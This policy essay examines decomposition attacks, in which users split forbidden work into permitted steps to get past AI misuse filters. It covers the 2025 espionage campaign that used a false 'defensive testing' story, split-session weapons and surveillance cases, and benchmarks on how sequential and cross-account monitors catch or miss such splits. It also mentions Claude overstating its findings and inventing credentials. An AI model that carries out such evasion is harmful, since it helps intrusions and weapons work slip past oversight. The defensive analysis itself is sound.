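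A company can avoid part of this conflict by limiting the task instead of the user. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos. Pogorelec reports that Claude Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme. A product limited to scanning and repairing code gives a dishonest customer fewer ways to do harm than an open prompt does, although a list of flaws in somebody else's software would still be useful to a thief. The arrangement suits defenders who want to fix their own programs, but it does little for a freelancer without an enterprise plan or an analyst who has to take apart malware.

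## Splitting a forbidden task into permitted steps

Verified access restricts who may ask for forbidden work, but some users never ask for it openly. They split the forbidden task into smaller requests, each of which the rules permit, and combine the results themselves.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call this a decomposition attack. A user splits a harmful goal into a sequence of requests that together accomplish it, though no single request does. A filter that blocks a request only when that request accomplishes something on the list will block none of them. Better wording in the list would not fix this, because the fault lies in the unit of assessment, meaning whatever the company compares with the list.

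Adding the individual steps to the list would repeat the mistake of the broad entry against all network scanning in the worked example, where fewer than 1 in 100 stops were correct. Splitting a job also isn't suspicious in itself. Programmers divide large jobs because small pieces are easier to check, and many agents divide a job among several copies of themselves.

### DNA orders split by size or supplier

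Companies that make DNA to order faced this problem long before AI agents existed. They compare the genetic sequences customers order with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. But a short piece of a dangerous sequence may look harmless, and a supplier that receives an order for only one piece can't tell what it would form when joined to the others.

American policy deals with this partly by setting a minimum length for the sequences that suppliers check. Under the White House rules described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened their orders. According to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins, suppliers were to check sequences of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) or more, and to check in stretches of 50 from 13 October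 2026.

A lower minimum length makes it harder to avoid screening by splitting a sequence into short pieces. It also tends to produce more false alarms, because related organisms share many short sequences, so a harmless microbe can match a dangerous relative. The original rules accounted for this by exempting any sequence that also occurs in an unregulated organism.

Changing the minimum does not address orders split among different suppliers. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the American policy group ARI, objects that suppliers evaluate individual orders rather than "aggregate intent". AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* proposes that suppliers share information to catch split orders. Sharing order information could reveal a company's unpublished research to competitors.

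The framework's other duties help somewhat. A summary, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, lists checking customers, reporting suspicious orders to the FBI and keeping order records. Customer checks work no matter how short the piece is, because they examine the buyer rather than the sequence. Records let investigators connect separate orders, though perhaps only after the customer has received them.

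It is unclear how much of this is still binding. The May 2025 executive order that overturned the policy on dangerous biology research also directed agencies to revise or replace the screening framework. As of September 2026 ASPR had posted no replacement, so it was uncertain whether the reduction to 50 nucleotides due in October would apply. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a funding condition and then to uncertainty. Separate health department guidance, summarised in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, also recommends screening 50-nucleotide stretches and extends the checks to harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. In a June 2026 open letter, researchers and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

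### Cash deposits: splitting as an offence in itself

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Customers could avoid the report by making several smaller deposits, so in 1986 Congress made the splitting itself a crime. The statute, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids anyone to "structure or assist in structuring" a transaction to evade the report. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the offender breaks another federal law at the same time or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

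FFIEC's *Appendix G*, from the manual that US bank examiners use, quotes the official definition of structuring. Structuring can involve cash "in any amount", at one or more banks, on one or more days, and by one person or several acting together, so a customer can't escape the rule by changing banks or waiting a week. The definition applies only if the purpose is to evade the reporting requirement. Without that condition, it would cover nearly every cash deposit.

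Banks have to infer that purpose. If a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday, the manual warns examiners not to assume structuring. The bank may need to review the account's history and what it knows about the customer. A restaurant that takes in about $5,000 a day would make such deposits without trying to evade reporting. In export-control terms, the deposits are a red flag that the bank has to investigate before it draws a conclusion.

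The basic offence doesn't depend on where the money came from. A shopkeeper who earned it honestly and splits a deposit because they dislike government reports commits the same crime as a drug dealer who does so. The rule is broad, but it burdens honest customers little, because they can lawfully deposit the whole sum at once and let the bank file its report. When an AI company's filter blocks a lawful request, the user is in a much worse position, because asking openly leads to a refusal and the work doesn't get done.

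Banks also have a simpler calculation to make, because two deposits of $9,900 add up to $19,800. A network scan and a login script can't be added up this way, and whether the two together amount to a break-in depends on whose network it is.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known example of the problem is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

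Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack, making perhaps four to six important decisions per target. They gave Claude the work in small pieces and told it the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy had a whole section against computer intrusion, and earlier wording would hardly have permitted espionage either, so a missing entry doesn't explain why splitting the task worked. The false purpose mattered because real security firms ask for the same steps, and a model that sees only one step has little to check the stated purpose against.

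Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from sustained activity across the whole series of requests. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could have done. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying organisations that had been targets. Some of the intrusions had succeeded before Anthropic detected the campaign.

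The 80 to 90% figure measures effort, and it is Anthropic's own estimate from records that outsiders can't examine. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its results.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an Iranian user was building software to spy on people inside Iran, using free accounts in 16 organisations with one operator each. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller sessions. This was not a controlled comparison, so the two sets of requests may have differed in other ways too.

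In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group spread the work over several sessions so that no single session revealed the work's full purpose. The group test-fired one rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had also built simulation software that ran without Claude, which it could still use after the ban.

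A Russian procurement manager asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, apparently to obtain European goods for government and defence customers despite export controls. Anthropic calls each request "individually mundane", but the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way round European trade controls. A split task therefore doesn't always meet the strict definition, because one step may reveal the purpose. A company that reviews the sessions together can use such a briefing to interpret the other requests, which would look like ordinary business if judged separately.

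Other operations split the work among different companies' models. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people within two weeks. Claude wrote the personas' messages, while other companies' models edited pictures and suggested replies for the studio's human workers. Anthropic says no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money.

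In a biology case, a reseller's platform served virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers arranged for another company's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse. Some of the traffic went through a service that kept no record of the content, which limited what Anthropic could review. Anthropic doesn't say the virologists meant any harm.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and could choose only from operations it had detected. They show that people split forbidden work in practice, but not how often they do so or how many succeed unnoticed.

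### Monitors that read the accumulating sequence

A company can respond by having its monitor consider more than one request at a time. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. According to Pramod and colleagues, Chen's team split harmful agent tasks into series of harmless-looking requests, had people check those requests, and had monitors judge them as they accumulated. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harmful series harder to recognise.

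Pramod and colleagues built a larger benchmark from the same material, with about 6,200 transcripts of an agent working with a user and tools. Some transcripts contain split tasks, usually of about seven requests, and others contain instructions that an outsider has hidden in something the agent reads. They added harmless transcripts for comparison and ran 17 monitor set-ups.

AUC, a measure of overall detection, is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. Several monitors reached about 0.95 on split tasks.

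The monitors did much worse on timing. The researchers marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first committed to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. In one example, the window runs from message 25, where the agent commits to sending a password-stealing e-mail, to message 68, where it passes on the stolen data. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the window. The table shows the results for four set-ups that used the same underlying model, with at most 10% of harmless transcripts flagged.

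| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the user's overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant passages picked out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

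Reading the conversation cut the share of missed transcripts from 22% to between 4% and 7%. But the monitor that read only the current message still did surprisingly well for a test of split tasks. By definition, no single request in these transcripts accomplishes the harmful goal, but some of the agent's actions can still look harmful, such as sending the password-stealing e-mail. The benchmark is therefore probably easier than a case like the Russian procurement, in which nearly every step was ordinary office work.

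Most of the badly timed flags came too early. In a sample of 21, the researchers found that many fell on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. An early flag may be acceptable when the transcript does end in harm, since a company would rather stop a phishing campaign at the drafting stage. It becomes a problem when the user would have gone no further or the agent was about to refuse. The researchers tested the second case using copies of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses. When it refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of the copies on most models.

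The false-alarm limit is also high. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the monitor in the worked example would flag nearly 100,000 lawful tasks a month to catch about 95 harmful ones, so fewer than 1 flag in 1,000 would be correct. A company could use such a monitor to choose cases for a closer automatic check, but could hardly justify blocking users or closing accounts on its flags alone.

Giving a monitor more context doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite work in which an agent spread a hidden task over several batches of code. Monitors that simply saw more of the history missed it, but one that tracked accumulating suspicion caught it. In the table, too, the set-up that first selected what was relevant had the best timing.

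### What simulated transcripts leave open

One language model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agent's replies in the Oxford benchmark and, for most of it, also made up the tools' output. The agent never ran a program or sent an e-mail. Real tools fail, return unexpected results and lead agents into detours, which might make a harmful series harder to recognise or a harmless one look stranger. The researchers found that monitors based on other models gave similar results, but they tested those monitors on Gemma's transcripts too.

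The harm windows are also uncertain. Language models marked where harm began. When a second model independently marked 40 transcripts, it chose exactly the same message as the first in 67.5% of cases. The researchers also picked each monitor's best setting after seeing the test results, and fixing the setting in advance lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

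Above all, the transcripts can't show what happens when an attacker adapts to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't measure robustness to an intentional adversary, which is a serious limitation for research on deliberate splitting. The benchmark also can't show how often a monitor would flag real penetration testers or virologists, whose lawful work looks far more like an attack than the average harmless transcript does. Each transcript is one conversation, so the figures don't apply to users who spread their work over several.

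### Experiments with separate sessions and accounts

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models the parts of two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an improvised weapon. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the parts were in one prompt, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each came in a new session. Splitting made no meaningful difference on two of the nine models, so a model's own training can offer some protection.

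Experts first list the components of a known kind of attack. After every session, the proposed monitor adds any listed components the user has obtained to the account's inventory, and it flags the account when the inventory reaches a set share of the list. It ignores what users say about their purpose, since they can easily lie about it.

This avoids the problem of hidden intentions, but it requires another list, this time of components, which could also cover too much or too little. Marks also remain no matter how much harmless work follows. A web designer who builds login pages and newsletters for many clients could slowly collect marks for several parts of a phishing kit without doing anything wrong. Letting old marks expire would reduce that risk, but it would also help an attacker who waits between steps.

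The inventory covers only one account, so it does not carry over when a user switches to another. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) identifies the same weakness in its own account-level defence, which depends on each user keeping a stable identity. It says that verifying who owns an account could help, and that creating and switching accounts may leave signs a company can detect.

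In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried monitoring across accounts. They simulated attacks divided among many users, which an ordinary monitor caught only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Their system scores each request for suspicion, groups similar requests from different accounts, and has a language model examine a group once its combined suspicion is high enough. It caught the divided attacks about 30% earlier and caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

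The "attacks" in that experiment were exercises from security competitions, which Brown and colleagues used as a realistic substitute for crime. They don't think companies should refuse such exercises. But a university class doing the same exercise from 40 accounts would look a lot like a coordinated attack, and the experiment doesn't show how the system would distinguish the two.

### Choosing a unit of assessment

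The table compares five units, from the smallest to the largest.

| Unit | Split tasks it can catch | Cost in privacy | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Only those with a step that looks suspicious by itself | The company need not keep anything | A lawful request that resembles an attack |
| Session | Those completed in one conversation | The monitor rereads the conversation as it grows | A long security test with the client's permission |
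| Account | Those spread over days or weeks | The company keeps and combines a user's history | A freelancer with many unrelated clients |
| Several accounts | Those divided among users of one company | The company compares strangers' work | A class doing the same exercise |
| Several providers | Those divided among companies | Companies pass information about users to each other | One company's mistake, repeated by the others |

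Even the largest unit misses steps that people carry out with downloaded models or without AI.

A company that judges whole accounts instead of single requests has to do more than count flags. Suppose each lawful request has an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag. A customer whose agent sends 2,000 requests a month would have about an 86% chance of at least one flag and a 32% chance of three or more. If the company suspended accounts after three flags in a month, it would suspend about a third of honest customers this active every month. Flags are evidence of splitting only when the flagged requests fit together as parts of one project.

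Broad searches also find a lot of lawful work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the search started with users the company already had reason to suspect.

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and the description fits better as the monitor examines more of a user's activity together. A lawyer or a doctor may accept a filter that scans each question but object to a permanent file of everything they have asked. European guidance on the AI Act warns providers against "general monitoring" of their customers. Some businesses pay for services that retain no content, which makes account-level checks impossible unless the provider keeps at least a summary. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that offering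 the most capable models safely in that field requires retaining some data.

A company can limit the intrusion on users' privacy by reviewing different amounts of activity for different forbidden uses. It might judge spam one request at a time and keep a longer history only for weapons and serious computer intrusions, where a missed case could do far more damage. It could also store the marks on an inventory instead of the conversations, and have employees read the originals only after an automatic check has found several related marks. The marks would still reveal something about the user, and an employee couldn't tell from them alone whether they were mistaken.

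Companies can also share information without sharing customers' conversations. Anthropic found a network of fake political accounts in Kenya after OpenAI told it about a returning offender on OpenAI's own service. A tip like this concerns someone one company has already investigated, and the second company still has to find its own evidence, so it exposes far fewer honest users than a shared database would. However, it comes too late to prevent the first offence.

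### Three ways to word the rule

A larger unit helps only if the rule gives the company grounds to act on what it finds. A drafter can write that rule in three ways:

- **Ban the end:** "Do not break into a computer network without permission, or attempt to."
- **Ban knowing contribution:** "Do not carry out any step that you know will help somebody do so."
- **Ban the splitting:** "Do not divide a task in order to keep safeguards from recognising it."

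The table applies each wording to five people.

| Person | Ban on the end | Ban on knowing contribution | Ban on splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy who divides a break-in into small tasks to get past a filter | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A freelancer who writes one part of the spy's software and knows what it is for | Unclear | Covered | Not covered, unless they help with the splitting |
| A freelancer who writes the same part without knowing | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
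| A malware analyst who splits a lawful question because a filter blocked it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| An engineer who splits a large lawful job to keep it manageable | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Banning the end goal is the simplest approach, and most usage policies already do it. The ban applies to the spy however many steps the work is split into. It is hard to enforce, because the company must connect the steps before it can show their purpose. The words "or attempt to" are important because they let the company act before the break-in. Anthropic's clauses on building surveillance tools and compiling profiles also forbid some intermediate products.

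A ban on knowingly contributing to a forbidden project covers people who help with it but don't complete it. Like the American catch-all export rules, it depends on what the helpers know, so it misses those who are told nothing. According to Anthropic, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A contribution rule would have applied to the directors who divided up the work, but not to the researchers who believed this. An AI agent that carries out one step for a dishonest user is in much the same position as those researchers, so a drafter should make the rule depend on what the person instructing the agent knows.

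The ban on splitting resembles the banking law. Its great advantage is that the company doesn't have to prove what the user ultimately wanted. If a user is refused and then requests the same thing in six parts, the record is good evidence of evasion. But the rule also covers the malware analyst, who has done no harm and may have had no other way to finish the job. Bank customers know the threshold is $10,000, whereas users of an AI model usually discover a filter's limits only when a request is blocked. Over-inclusive filters would make this worse, because blocking more lawful work would lead honest users to rephrase and divide their requests more often.

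Splitting therefore works better as a reason to investigate than as an offence in itself. The company could ask the analyst what the work is for, or send them to its verification programme, and close accounts only when the pieces add up to a forbidden end. A stricter rule would be easier to defend for weapons of mass destruction, where few people have a lawful need to get round a block and a mistake could kill many people. Even then, the company should offer a quick way to ask for permission, so that an honest user who is refused has an alternative to splitting.

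A company could also copy the phrase "at one or more financial institutions" and forbid users to divide a task among several AI providers. The banking definition can work because every American bank has to follow the same law and report to the same government. But an AI company sees only its own customers' requests, and nobody can combine them with the requests sent to other providers.
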